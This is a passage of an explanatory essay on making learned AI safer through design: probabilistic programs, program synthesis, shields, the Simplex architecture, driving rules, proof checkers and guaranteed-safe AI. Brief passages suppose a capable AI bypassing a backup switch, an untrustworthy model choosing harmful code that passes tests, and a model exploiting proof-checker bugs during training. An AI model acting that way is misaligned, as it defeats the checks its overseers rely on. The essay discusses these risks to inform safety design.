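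Some staff still hoped to rescue the work, and others left. The setback did not make MIRI's leaders more hopeful about aligning learned systems. MIRI (2025) says it focused mainly on technical research until about 2022 and now mostly tries to warn the public and policymakers, while supporting a small amount of in-house alignment research. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) shows that the institute was campaigning for a global halt to frontier AI development by June 2026. Soares's current position still reflects a little of the old preference for limited systems. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings*, he wants governments to stop the training of general-purpose AI and researchers to work on specialised uses such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars.

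MIRI's failure is only weak evidence that transparent foundations are impossible. The organisation was small, spending about $7.7 million in total in 2020, and it worked on them for about three years and published almost nothing that others could build on. Its failure is better evidence about how long such a project would take, because the people who most wanted an alternative to gradient descent, and had thought about it longest, concluded that they would probably not have one in time.

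### Russell's well-founded components

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants AI research to return to earlier methods. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023), he recalls that for most of the field's history researchers broke intelligence into parts, worked out the mathematics of each part and put the parts together, much as aeronautical engineers do. They could usually predict whether a change to a design would improve it. Deep learning replaced this approach with training one large network end to end.

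Russell does not want to abolish learning. He describes AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, as a traditional game-playing program with deep networks as two of its components. Later that year, in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he wrote that large language models were probably one piece of the puzzle of general-purpose AI, and that nobody yet knew its shape.

He calls the kind of AI he wants "well-founded". In *Community Perspective*, an interview with Schmidt Sciences, the foundation that supports his project, he says people should be able to understand rigorously how such a system works, what it knows, what it wants and what it will do. His main tool is probabilistic programming. The programmer writes a program that describes how the world produces observations, including how likely each event is. A general algorithm then works backwards from an observation to its likely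 causes.

A program for the pump might state that the sensor is faulty in one treatment out of a thousand, that a faulty sensor gives an extreme reading half the time, and that a working one does so once in 10,000 treatments. When an extreme reading arrives, the chance that the sensor is faulty is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.5}{0.001 \times 0.5 + 0.999 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.83$$

The pump should therefore hold the dose and call a nurse. An engineer can work this out before any pump has recorded such a reading, and can trace the answer to three written numbers. If extreme readings also come from something the program leaves out, such as a kinked tube, the answer will be wrong, but a reviewer can see that the program does not account for tubes.

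The method has worked on a hard problem. Arora, Russell and colleagues used it to detect earthquakes and explosions with the sensor network that monitors for nuclear tests (*Global Seismic Monitoring as Probabilistic Inference*, 2010). Their system had better precision and recall than the software then in use, and it found some events that human analysts had missed. The researchers specified how seismic events occur and how their signals travel, then fitted the model to past data. The system therefore still relied on some learning, but the researchers knew what the learned parameters meant.

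Seismology suits this approach because physicists already had a good theory of how waves travel. Russell argues more broadly that general intelligence needs knowledge anyway. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* gives the example of LIGO, the observatory that detects gravitational waves. Its inventors had to know physics, and they did not learn it from billions of examples of earlier gravitational-wave observatories. This is a good argument that a capable AI must contain knowledge, but a weaker argument that people must write it in, since a language model may learn a lot of physics from textbooks, in a form that nobody can inspect. The same page calls Russell's project an "alternative bet" to deep learning, which is fair because the project has not yet produced a general-purpose system.

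### A readable goal can still be the wrong goal

Even a perfectly understood AI needs an objective. A hand-written planner searches for the plan that scores best on that objective, so it will also find plans that score well only because the designers left something out of it. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold.

Suppose a designer tells a pump's planner to minimise the pain a patient reports, and past data suggest that a dose of $d$ milligrams leaves a pain score of

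$$\frac{8}{1+d}$$

An error in the objective does more damage when the search is better. The formula gives a dose of 3 mg a score of 2 and a dose of 7 mg a score of 1. The score keeps falling as the dose rises, and nothing in the formula represents breathing. If 10 mg kills and the pump can deliver 20 mg, a planner that compares every possible dose to find the lowest score will choose 20 mg. A cruder planner that tried only the doses doctors normally use would choose a safe one. A network trained to imitate doctors would probably also stay near the doses in its examples.

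One clear advantage of a designed planner is that its objective is written down, so a reviewer can notice that breathing is missing. Russell observes that with language models "we don't even know what their objectives are". Design addresses goal misgeneralisation, because nobody has to guess which goal the system picked up, but it does not solve the problem of a flawed objective.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes making the machine uncertain about what people want and having it learn their preferences from what they do. Such a machine would have a reason to ask before giving an unusual dose. But it would depend on learning for its goals, where a mistake could do the most harm.

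### Should safety work begin with learning?

Christiano had already argued, in reply to Jessica Taylor's *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, that safety research should start with learning because it dominates powerful AI and poses the hardest safety problem. Taylor had objected that his scheme at the time, an early version of amplification, could only make safe versions of systems that work through learning, so it offered no safe alternative to a competing system whose power came from search or logic.

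Taylor thought learning works where the world supplies feedback. A system can learn to recognise objects because someone can tell it when it is wrong. Philosophy has no such feedback, and people who do it rely on reasoning that their past corrections do not fully explain. She listed three ways to build a powerful AI that Christiano's scheme could not copy:

- engineers could imitate the organisation of the human brain without fully explaining why it works,
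- they could evolve an AI by natural selection in one large simulated world, or
- they could come to understand reasoning well enough to write it down.

Christiano mostly accepted her description of his position. His third reason for starting with learning was that learning also seemed to be the hard part of the alternatives. Whenever he tried to analyse evolution, the fine-tuning of a brain-like design, or reasoning itself, he got stuck at the point where something had been learned. He hoped to find safe versions of each important ingredient of AI that could be combined. He expected search to be fairly easy to add to a safe learner, but said it was harder to know what a useful logic-based technique would look like.

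His first reason is stronger now that the leading AI systems are mostly learned. The third is weaker because it rests on where one researcher's analysis stalled. The seismic system is consistent with it, though, since its designers wrote the structure by hand and still took numbers from data. Taylor's point remains important for a different reason, which is that developers now connect learned models to search, planning and other software. A learned component that is harmless alone may cause harm in such a system, because a search can exploit its small errors.

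In the discussion below the post, Wei Dai, who has long written about AI safety, asked how anyone could trust a reasoning process that contained an opaque part. By "opaque" he meant a complex object not designed to be easy to reason about, such as an ordinary microprocessor, which may have hidden flaws. He saw two ways to become confident in an AI's reasoning. The first is to understand why each step is right, which he thought impossible if one step is a learned imitation of a human. The second is to show that the whole process reaches about the same conclusions as a group of people thinking carefully in a safe environment, but he did not see how to do this in the time available.

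Christiano replied that he would happily use a toaster, a relativity textbook or a SAT solver (a program that finds values satisfying a logical formula) made by someone less capable than himself, even without understanding how that person thought. Dai agreed about the toaster, because people have plenty of experience with toasters, and about the solver when its answers are easy to check. But he thought an AI facing superintelligent rivals would need much stronger assurance, since a rival could exploit a subtle mistake that would never matter otherwise. Christiano was more cautious than Dai about the solver. He wrote that if a powerful adversary chose the answers, they would not seem safe for anything, because there may be many correct answers and the adversary can choose the most harmful one.

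Christiano and Dai did not settle the matter. Christiano thought an AI needed only to be competent and to help people stay in control, but Dai did not see how anyone would prove that an AI did so.

### Cyc and the bitter lesson

The largest attempt to write down general knowledge by hand is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Lenat wanted a computer to have common sense, so his team wrote rules such as "every tree is a plant" and "plants eventually die" in a logical language. An inference program combined the rules to answer questions and could show each step of its reasoning. Lenat hoped Cyc would eventually know enough to learn most of the rest by reading.

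In 1986 he estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. Yuxi Liu's history of the project, *Cyc* (2025), puts the total at about 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or about $7 and eight minutes of work per rule. Cyc's company, Cycorp, found paying customers, but Cyc never gained the ability to teach itself or became a general intelligence.

Cyc also shows that a system can be too large to read as a whole even when each part is readable. At ten seconds per rule, a reviewer working 2,000 hours a year would need about 42 years to read all 30 million rules once, before considering how they interact. The reviewer could still check any single conclusion, because Cyc can produce the argument for it, which a language model cannot reliably do.

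One logic-based project, run mostly in private by one company, cannot settle whether hand-built intelligence is possible. Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, drew on a broader set of cases in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge of the subject into their systems. This helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but search and learning, general methods that could use more computation, eventually did much better. He thought the contents of minds were too complex to write in by hand, and that researchers should build in only methods for discovering them.

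Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people were still designing systems and had only changed which parts they designed. Image-recognition networks work well partly because someone built in the assumption that a cat is still a cat in another part of the picture. In *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?* (2019), the machine learning researcher Max Welling agreed with Sutton about problems with abundant data. But for situations far from a system's data, which matter most for safety, he thought the system needs built-in structure.

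Later developments in chess mostly support Sutton's argument. Stockfish's developers added a small learned network in 2020 because it judged positions better than their handcrafted features, and in 2023 they removed the handcrafted evaluation. They kept the hand-written search, which also fits his argument because search is one of the methods he recommends.

The bitter lesson is about performance. It suggests that learned systems will usually, eventually, outperform systems whose knowledge people write in by hand. It gives no reason to think that learned systems are safer, and even if they performed better at every task, the problem of unseen situations would remain unsolved.

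### Learned models that write readable programs

Cyc was expensive because people had to write every rule. Language models can now write programs in seconds, so designers might use an opaque model to write a transparent system and then run only that system.

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, works roughly like this. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. In one application, the program had to help decide which machine in a data centre should run a waiting job. If the job would take up a share $c$ of a machine's free processor capacity and a share $m$ of its free memory, the program that AlphaEvolve found gives the machine the score

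$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

A machine scores $-3$ if the job would take half of its processor capacity and half of its memory, and about $-10.1$ if the job would take 10% of the processor capacity and 90% of the memory. The formula therefore avoids leaving machines with idle processors and no memory. Google reported that the formula recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. DeepMind said that Google preferred the formula to a network trained by reinforcement learning because it performed better and engineers could interpret, debug and predict it.

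A reader can learn things from this formula that no number of test runs would be guaranteed to reveal. For example, it fails for a job that needs no memory, because it would divide by zero. Similarly, if the pump's policy B, which delivers a lethal dose once in ten million treatments, were a 20-line program, a programmer could find the line responsible without seeing the trigger occur.

Researchers have used the same idea to write models of an environment. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach and colleagues gave a language model the rules of a game in plain language and some recorded play. The model wrote Python code for the legal moves and their consequences, and revised the code when it didn't match the recordings. A standard search algorithm then used the code to choose moves. Playing this way matched or beat having Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading language model at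 the time, choose moves directly in nine of ten games. Although a learned model wrote the code, anyone could check it against the rules.

*PoE-World* (2025), by Piriyakulkij and colleagues, handles messier environments by combining many small programs, each of which predicts one regularity. If program $i$ gives a possible next observation $o$ the probability $p_i(o)$, the combined prediction is

$$p(o) \propto \prod_i p_i(o)^{\theta_i}$$

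where the weight $\theta_i$ says how much to trust that program. Suppose one program says a ball will move right with probability 0.8, another says 0.6, and both have a weight of 1. "Right" then gets $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$ and "left" gets $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$, so the combined probability of "right" is $0.48/0.56$, or about 86%. People can read each small program, but the weights come from data. The researchers tested the method on video games, including Pong, and supplied a list of the objects on the screen, so it did not have to recognise them from the raw picture.

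Another route is to train a network first and then turn it into a program. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes that researchers look inside the network, extract what it has learned and put it in a formal language they can reason about, so that they don't have to treat advanced AI as a black box. Michaud and colleagues tried this in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024). They trained small networks on 62 simple computing tasks, such as adding binary numbers, and automatically turned the networks for 32 of these tasks into working Python programs. Nobody has done anything comparable for a large language model.

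Some tasks are also hard to write as code. Jeremy Berman worked on the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. His first system had a language model write and improve Python programs. In 2025 he switched to instructions in plain English, because some of the rules were awkward to express in Python. The instructions were still readable, but unlike the Python programs, they needed a language model, which is opaque, to carry them out.

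These results do much more to make programs easier to write than to make them easier to check. A person can read a four-term formula in a minute, but a program that ran a company might have millions of lines, and a learned model could produce them faster than anyone could review them. Readable code can also mislead. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers competed to write innocent-looking code that did something harmful. Christiano's worry about the SAT solver applies here too, because many programs pass the same tests, and an untrustworthy model could select a harmful one. The approach looks most promising where the program is short or can be checked with a separate proof.

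### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture, a London AI company, proposed a compromise between hand-written intelligence and a single large network. Its founders, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, described it in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023). They wanted to build systems that reason as people do, in steps a person can follow, with limits on their abilities that users know in advance. They called any part that works without anyone understanding why "magic", and aimed to use as little of it as possible.

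A cognitive emulation could still contain language models. Suppose the pump's maker wants a review of 50 drug trials. One large model could read them all and write a conclusion. The kind of system Conjecture proposed might instead have a model extract the dose and the number of deaths from each trial, use ordinary code to add up the figures, and apply a written rule to decide which doses need a closer look. A person could check each extracted number against the trial, and a mistake by the model would affect one entry in a table.

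It is much less clear that this works for tasks nobody knows how to break into steps. In the discussion of Taylor's post, one participant raised a similar problem for a scheme of Christiano's, which is that arguments change people's minds in ways they cannot fully put into words. A process that keeps only what someone can write down may therefore fail to reproduce what a person would conclude after thinking for longer. A cognitive emulation that leaves out this unspoken part may be much less capable than the people it imitates, but using a large network to supply it would bring back most of the "magic".

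The 2023 proposal did not include a working system. In December 2024 Conjecture published a roadmap for what it now called cognitive software, which again described plans. The public case for the idea still rests more on argument than on demonstrated results. Leahy has meanwhile campaigned, as MIRI does, for governments to prevent the development of superintelligence.

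## What do designed limits around a learned component guarantee?

The most common compromise between learning and design is to let a learned component propose each action and have a designed component decide whether the system may carry it out. Only the designed component has to be understood and simple enough to analyse. Its guarantee holds for every policy that training might have produced, including ones like the infusion pump's policy B, with its rare lethal dose.

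### How a shield works

KataGo's passing rule was a shield that researchers wrote by hand against one known attack. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how a computer can derive a shield from a safety rule. One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent learns when to open and close the inlet valve so as to save energy, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. The construction has four steps:

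1. The designers state the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for saying what must hold at each moment. The water level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds.
2. They write a model of the system that contains only what matters for the rule. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. The model leaves out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which is what the agent has to learn.
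3. A program finds the states from which the system can stay safe. It treats the problem as a game against an opponent who controls the flows. Starting with every state that obeys the rule, it removes those from which the opponent could force a violation whatever the valve does. Each removal may make other states unsafe, so the program repeats this until nothing changes.
4. In use, the shield permits an action only if the action is certain to lead to one of the remaining states.

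The game for the tank has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres if the valve closed for three seconds. A monitor that reacted only when the tank was about to overflow would act too late. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge.

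A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. If it replaces unsafe choices, the agent may never learn to avoid them, because they do no harm during training. The shield must then stay in place for as long as the agent is in use.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if the model is correct, a shielded agent never breaks the rule, even in the first training episode, when it has learned nothing. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only when, under the model, that action could lead to a violation.

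Both proofs depend on the model. The program that solves the game counts any event the model rules out as a win for the agent, so the shield is not built to handle such events. If a worn valve lets in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres can bring the level to 102.

The guarantee also covers only the rule as written. A maximum dose would stop policy B from giving most patients a lethal amount, even though nobody had found the trigger, but it would not save a frail patient for whom a permitted dose is lethal.

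### A simple backup for a complex controller

Blocking an action is not enough for a system that has to do something at every moment, such as an aircraft in flight. The Simplex architecture, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha, pairs a complex controller with a simple backup that engineers can verify, and switches to the backup before the complex controller can do harm.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast program only rearrange the items, not add, delete or change any, and then check that the result is in order. If the result is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, and the user gets the fast program's speed whenever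 that program works. Sha points out that the same would hold if a person did the fast sorting.

Unlike a list, a command to an aircraft often can't be checked for correctness, because nobody can say exactly which command is right. Simplex therefore uses a weaker test. It accepts any command, even a mediocre one, that leaves the system in a state from which the backup can keep it stable, and rejects all others.

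Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software is sophisticated and works well over a wide range of conditions. The backup uses control laws first developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. When the normal software is in control, it should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the backup can handle, so it may not be able to use all of its abilities.

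According to Sha, the guarantee holds only if faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the backup or the switch, the backup runs in time, and the backup works correctly under all the faults the designers assumed. The first condition is the hardest to meet when the complex component is a capable AI, because it might bypass the switch in a way that no ordinary software fault would. Isolation designed to contain AI agents failed several times in 2026.

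In the classic version, engineers also have to verify the backup before the system is used. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) replaces this requirement with more extensive checks while the system runs. CPS stands for cyber-physical system, which is software that controls something physical. The backup can then be a complex program too, but engineers still have to trust the component that does the checking.

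### Guaranteed braking, on a dry road

A car that must not hit a stationary obstacle shows how much a guarantee of this kind can depend on one number. The car is moving at speed $v = 20$ m/s (72 km/h). Its brakes take effect after a delay $t = 0.5$ s and then slow it by $b = 5$ m/s². Before it stops, it travels

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 10 + 40 = 50 \text{ m}$$

A shield would therefore forbid any action that left a gap of less than 50 metres at this speed. The car can still drive up to the obstacle if it slows down. At 10 m/s, for example, it needs only 15 metres to stop. As long as the figures for the delay and braking are right, no learned driving policy can make the car crash into the obstacle.

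On a wet road, the same brakes might manage only 2.5 m/s². The car then needs $10 + 80 = 90$ metres. A shield that still assumes a dry road will let the car come within 50 metres at full speed, and the car will hit the obstacle at

$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 2.5 \times 40} \approx 14 \text{ m/s}$$

or about 51 km/h. The theorem remains true, since it only said what would happen if the brakes delivered 5 m/s². Simplex has the same weakness. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that it may not work after a physical failure, because the failure can change how the system responds and the backup was built for the old behaviour.

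If the designers assumed that the road was always wet, the shield would require a 90-metre gap on dry roads too, and in heavy traffic other drivers would keep moving into it. Designers have to weigh a guarantee that holds in more conditions against how usable the car is.

### Rules for driving in traffic

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye. RSS puts five common-sense rules into mathematical form: don't hit a car from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see well, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

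For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates by at most $a$ while responding and then brakes by at least $b$, and that the front car brakes by at most $B$. With both cars at 20 m/s, $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a = 2$, $b = 5$ and $B = 8$ m/s², the gap has to be about 29 metres. This is much less than the distance for a stationary obstacle because the front car also needs room to stop.

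The proof that the rear car never hits the front one works by induction. Before a collision, the gap must fall below $d_{\min}$. From that moment, the rear car has to respond and brake as the formula assumes, which leaves enough room for both cars to stop without touching. If the gap becomes safe again before they stop, the same argument applies the next time it falls below $d_{\min}$. With many cars around, the program calculates the limit each one places on acceleration and applies the strictest.

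If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when the formula assumed 8, the gap should have been about 34 metres, so the formula's 29 metres may not be enough. Assuming unlimited braking would remove this risk, but the car would then have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set these numbers because they determine how much risk everyone on the road accepts.

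RSS guarantees that a car won't cause an accident, as its rules define causing one. The car can still be hit. For example, if it is in the middle lane with others on every side, it can't stop one of them from swerving into it. If every driver followed the rules, there would be no accidents. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel. The researchers also ran the model's code in simulation to look for counterexamples and for disagreements between the model and simulated driving.

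None of this depends on how the car chooses its manoeuvres, so the driving policy can be learned. According to *Vision Zero* (2019), RSS was originally a "safety seal" for a self-driving car's decisions.

### Self-driving cars in 2026

Mobileye still lists RSS among its technologies. In *AV Safety*, Mobileye announced in May 2026 that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had certified Mobileye's safety approach for Level 4, at which a car drives without human help under stated conditions. Mobileye also uses separate models for sensing, planning and acting. According to Mobility Engineering's *Mobileye, VW Gearing Up for 100,000 AVs by 2033*, Mobileye and Volkswagen were testing about 100 robotaxis and planned to start driverless operation in the United States in the second half of 2026.

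Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, relies more heavily on learning. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large learned model that combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser distance sensors), predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car. A separate validation layer in the car then checks the path. The model also outputs a list of objects and a map of the road so that this layer can compare the path with them, which is much easier than interpreting the network's internal numbers.

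Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer a "separate, AI-based safety system", so it isn't just a set of written rules like RSS. The system checks paths against physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques that include reinforcement learning. Neither account contains a theorem, and if a learned component decides whether a path meets the limits, Waymo can't claim a guarantee like that of the water tank from the limits alone, even if they are strict.

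A fully end-to-end design uses one network to turn camera images into steering and braking. Tesla and the British company Wayve are the best-known developers to have moved toward this design. Such a network can learn from all its data at once, without engineers deciding what information passes between its parts. Waymo objects that nobody can easily tell how the network makes its decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial reason to say this about its rivals. Developers can also put a separate check around an end-to-end network.

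Waymo reported in December 2025 that its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, over well more than 100 million driverless miles. By August 2026 they had driven more than 200 million. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that such safety statistics had not been enough to win public trust, and that Waymo explained its architecture after its cars had killed several pets.

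We can't tell from these figures how much the validation layer contributed, because they compare Waymo's cars with human drivers rather than with the same cars driving the same streets without the layer. Waymo also uses three kinds of sensor and detailed maps, and it chooses where to operate and when a new version is ready. Any of these might explain much of the difference from human drivers or from a competitor. The record also combines many versions of the software.

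Even this record is too short to measure the rarest accidents. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted fewer than one fatal accident in a billion hours of driving, and calculated that a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show this. Waymo's 200 million miles are less than 1% of that. Simulation can supply more miles, but it may have errors that matter only for a new version of the software. For example, if the new version confuses human drivers with an odd manoeuvre, a simulator that accurately predicted the old version's accidents may not model how they would react.

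Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of a designed layer in *SafetyNet*. They trained a planner on 300 hours of human driving, then added a rule-based layer that checked its decisions and could replace them. The layer reduced the planner's collisions by 95%. They also used the combined system to drive a real car in downtown San Francisco. The reduction is good evidence that simple rules can catch many of a learned planner's mistakes, although a planner with so little training probably makes more mistakes for them to catch. One in twenty collisions also remained, so the layer falls far short of a worst-case guarantee.

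### When perception is learned

The braking shield depends on a measurement of the distance to the obstacle. If a learned detector misses a pedestrian, the shield correctly applies its rule to an empty road, and the car drives on. Engineers can prove the rule for every pedestrian position, but they have no comparable proof that the detector finds every pedestrian.

A partial remedy is to use several detectors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed that at least two independent subsystems should be able to detect any object, and argued that roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to test them. The arithmetic is appealing. If each subsystem makes a dangerous mistake in about one hour out of 32,000, and their mistakes are independent, both will fail together in about one hour out of a billion:

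$$(3.2 \times 10^{-5})^2 \approx 10^{-9}$$

By the $3/n$ rule, testing one subsystem to that standard takes about 95,000 hours without a failure, which is about 1/30,000 of the time needed to test the combination directly.

This only works if the two subsystems fail independently, though. If 1% of one subsystem's mistakes have a cause that also makes the other fail, such as an unusual object missing from both sets of training data, the two will fail together about 300 times too often. Using different kinds of sensor helps, since radar works in fog that a camera can't see through. But sensors that fail separately are less useful if one network combines their signals. In Waymo's 2025 account, the same part of the learned model generates both the car's path and the signals for checking it, so one mistake could affect both.

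*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a BMW system in which the car normally follows a comfortable path based on all its sensors. The system also calculates a safety limit from each sensor separately, and switches to a safe fallback path if the car violates two or more of these limits. Requiring two violations prevents a single faulty sensor from making the car brake unnecessarily, but it also means that an obstacle detected by only one sensor will not trigger the switch.

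Another option is a backup that uses no learning. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes several learned perception models that vote, together with a separate path that runs simpler, conventional algorithms. A conventional program might treat any cluster of lidar points above the road surface as something to avoid. It would not need to recognise pedestrians, so an unusual costume would make no difference. However, it might brake for a drifting plastic bag, and it would be poor at predicting that a child beside the road is about to run out.

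A system can also check whether its assumptions still hold. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that a self-driving car must keep checking whether visibility, its sensors and the road are still within the limits for which engineers validated it, and must assess how any change affects safety. In the braking example, a car that detected a wet road could slow to about 14.6 m/s, at which it could again stop within 50 metres. But a camera-based rain detector may itself be learned, in which case the guarantee depends on it in the same way.

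Designed limits are therefore most reliable when a simple instrument can measure the quantity the rule limits. A float can measure the level in a tank, and a pump can count the milligrams it delivers. A self-driving car, however, has to infer from images and echoes where other road users are and how slippery the road is, and today most of that inference is learned.

### Proof checkers

Mathematics avoids the perception problem because everything the designed component has to check is already written down. A learned model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, which spells out every definition and step. A small program then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. As with Sha's sorting example, finding a proof may be extremely hard even though checking it is routine. The result of the check doesn't depend on whether a mathematician or an opaque network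 wrote the proof, or on whether the network was trying to deceive anyone.

OpenAI tested the value of such checks on a large scale when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026, all written by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results. Many of the proofs had Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that those without could contain mistakes.

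Mistakes turned up within a day. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others to repair proofs, correct arguments or clarify conditions. Lean would reject a formal proof containing a sign error, but only about 42% of the main results had a formal version at that point. Confidence in the rest still depended on specialists reading the arguments, as it does for human mathematics.

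According to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026), a Lean check is meant to establish that the conclusion follows from the premises and rules. A result that passes can still be unimportant, already known, or different from the one its readers have in mind.

The twin prime conjecture is the famous unproven claim that there are infinitely many pairs of primes $p < q$ with $q - p \le 2$. If someone accidentally swaps the two letters and writes $p - q \le 2$, the left-hand side is always negative, so every pair of primes qualifies and a student could prove the statement in a few lines. Lean would rightly accept the proof, even though it proves nothing about twin primes. A mistake like this can be much harder to notice in a statement that uses dozens of specialised definitions.

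Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, makes the same qualification about its collection of 68 problems in Lean. It says anyone can be confident in a solution that passes, as long as the problem is formalised correctly. Google had formalised 50 of the problems, and Epoch AI had an AI formalise the other 18. Those 18 passed a first review, but Epoch AI warned that they might still contain errors.

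Lean's checker removes the need to trust a model's reasoning, but someone still has to read the formal statement and its definitions and decide whether they mean what the manuscript claims. This is usually far less work than checking the proof. Leaving that decision to the model would mean trusting the model again. The risk of a mismatch grows when the same model finds the proof and writes the Lean version, as OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says happened with an earlier set of ten results.

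The same method can check software. A learned model could write the pump's control program along with a proof that the dose never exceeds a limit, and a checker could reject any program whose proof fails. A programmer would not need to read the code to rule out a dose above that limit. But like the shield's guarantee, the proof would cover only the stated limit and would hold only if the pump behaves as assumed.

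### The checker as a reward

A proof checker can also provide the reward for training the model that writes the proofs, giving 1 for each proof that passes and 0 for the rest. It can grade millions of attempts, far more than people could. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in June 2025, about the long proofs that such training requires, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those". DeepMind's AlphaProof learned in this way, with Lean checking its attempts.

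For a fixed formal statement, this reward is about as close to correct as the score in Go. It becomes easier to exploit if the model can also choose the statement, because an easy statement earns the same reward as a hard one. The model may also find a bug in the checker that no mathematician would hit by accident, because over millions of attempts during training it is in effect searching for anything the checker accepts.

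Even a flawless proof checker guarantees less as a training reward than as a filter, because a model trained on its verdicts may still write nonsense about an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. A filter checks every proof before anyone relies on it, so the nonsense wastes only some computing time. Developers can use the same checker for both, but if it has a bug that the model learned to exploit in training, bad proofs will get through the filter too. Checking finished proofs with a separately written program that played no part in training would make that less likely.

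## Can such guarantees extend to general-purpose AI?

A shield for a water tank needs only a model of that tank, and a proof checker needs no model of the physical world. A general-purpose AI is harder to limit in this way because it might propose a drug, a computer program or a change to a power network, each of which affects people through a different chain of events.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 co-authors, sets out a scheme meant to cover all such cases. Each output of the powerful AI must pass through a verifier before it can affect the world. The verifier has a mathematical model of the world and a specification of acceptable effects. It lets the output through only if it can produce a certificate that the output meets the specification according to the model, and others can check the certificate.

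The guarantee doesn't have to rule out harm completely. In the paper's formal version, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Using a set lets the designers admit that they don't know the right probabilities. If $m$ is the set of distributions that the model allows and $\pi$ is the AI's policy, a typical guarantee would be

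$$\max_{P \in m} P(\text{harm} \mid \pi) \le \delta$$

The chance of harm is then at most $\delta$ under every distribution in the set. Dalrymple and his co-authors want the public to help decide how large $\delta$ may be. They also require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, which is very demanding for an AI that can do almost anything.

### Balancing an electricity grid

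Supply and demand on an electricity grid must match at every moment, so operators keep some generating capacity in reserve. Suppose an AI plans each half-hour in advance. It proposes to generate 30 gigawatts (GW) and keep 1.5 GW in reserve.

The world model contains two assumptions. Demand will be between 29.5 and 30.7 GW, and the model gives no probabilities within that range. Each of the two largest power stations supplies 1 GW and has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing during the half-hour, independently of the other. The specification limits the chance of a blackout to one in a million per half-hour.

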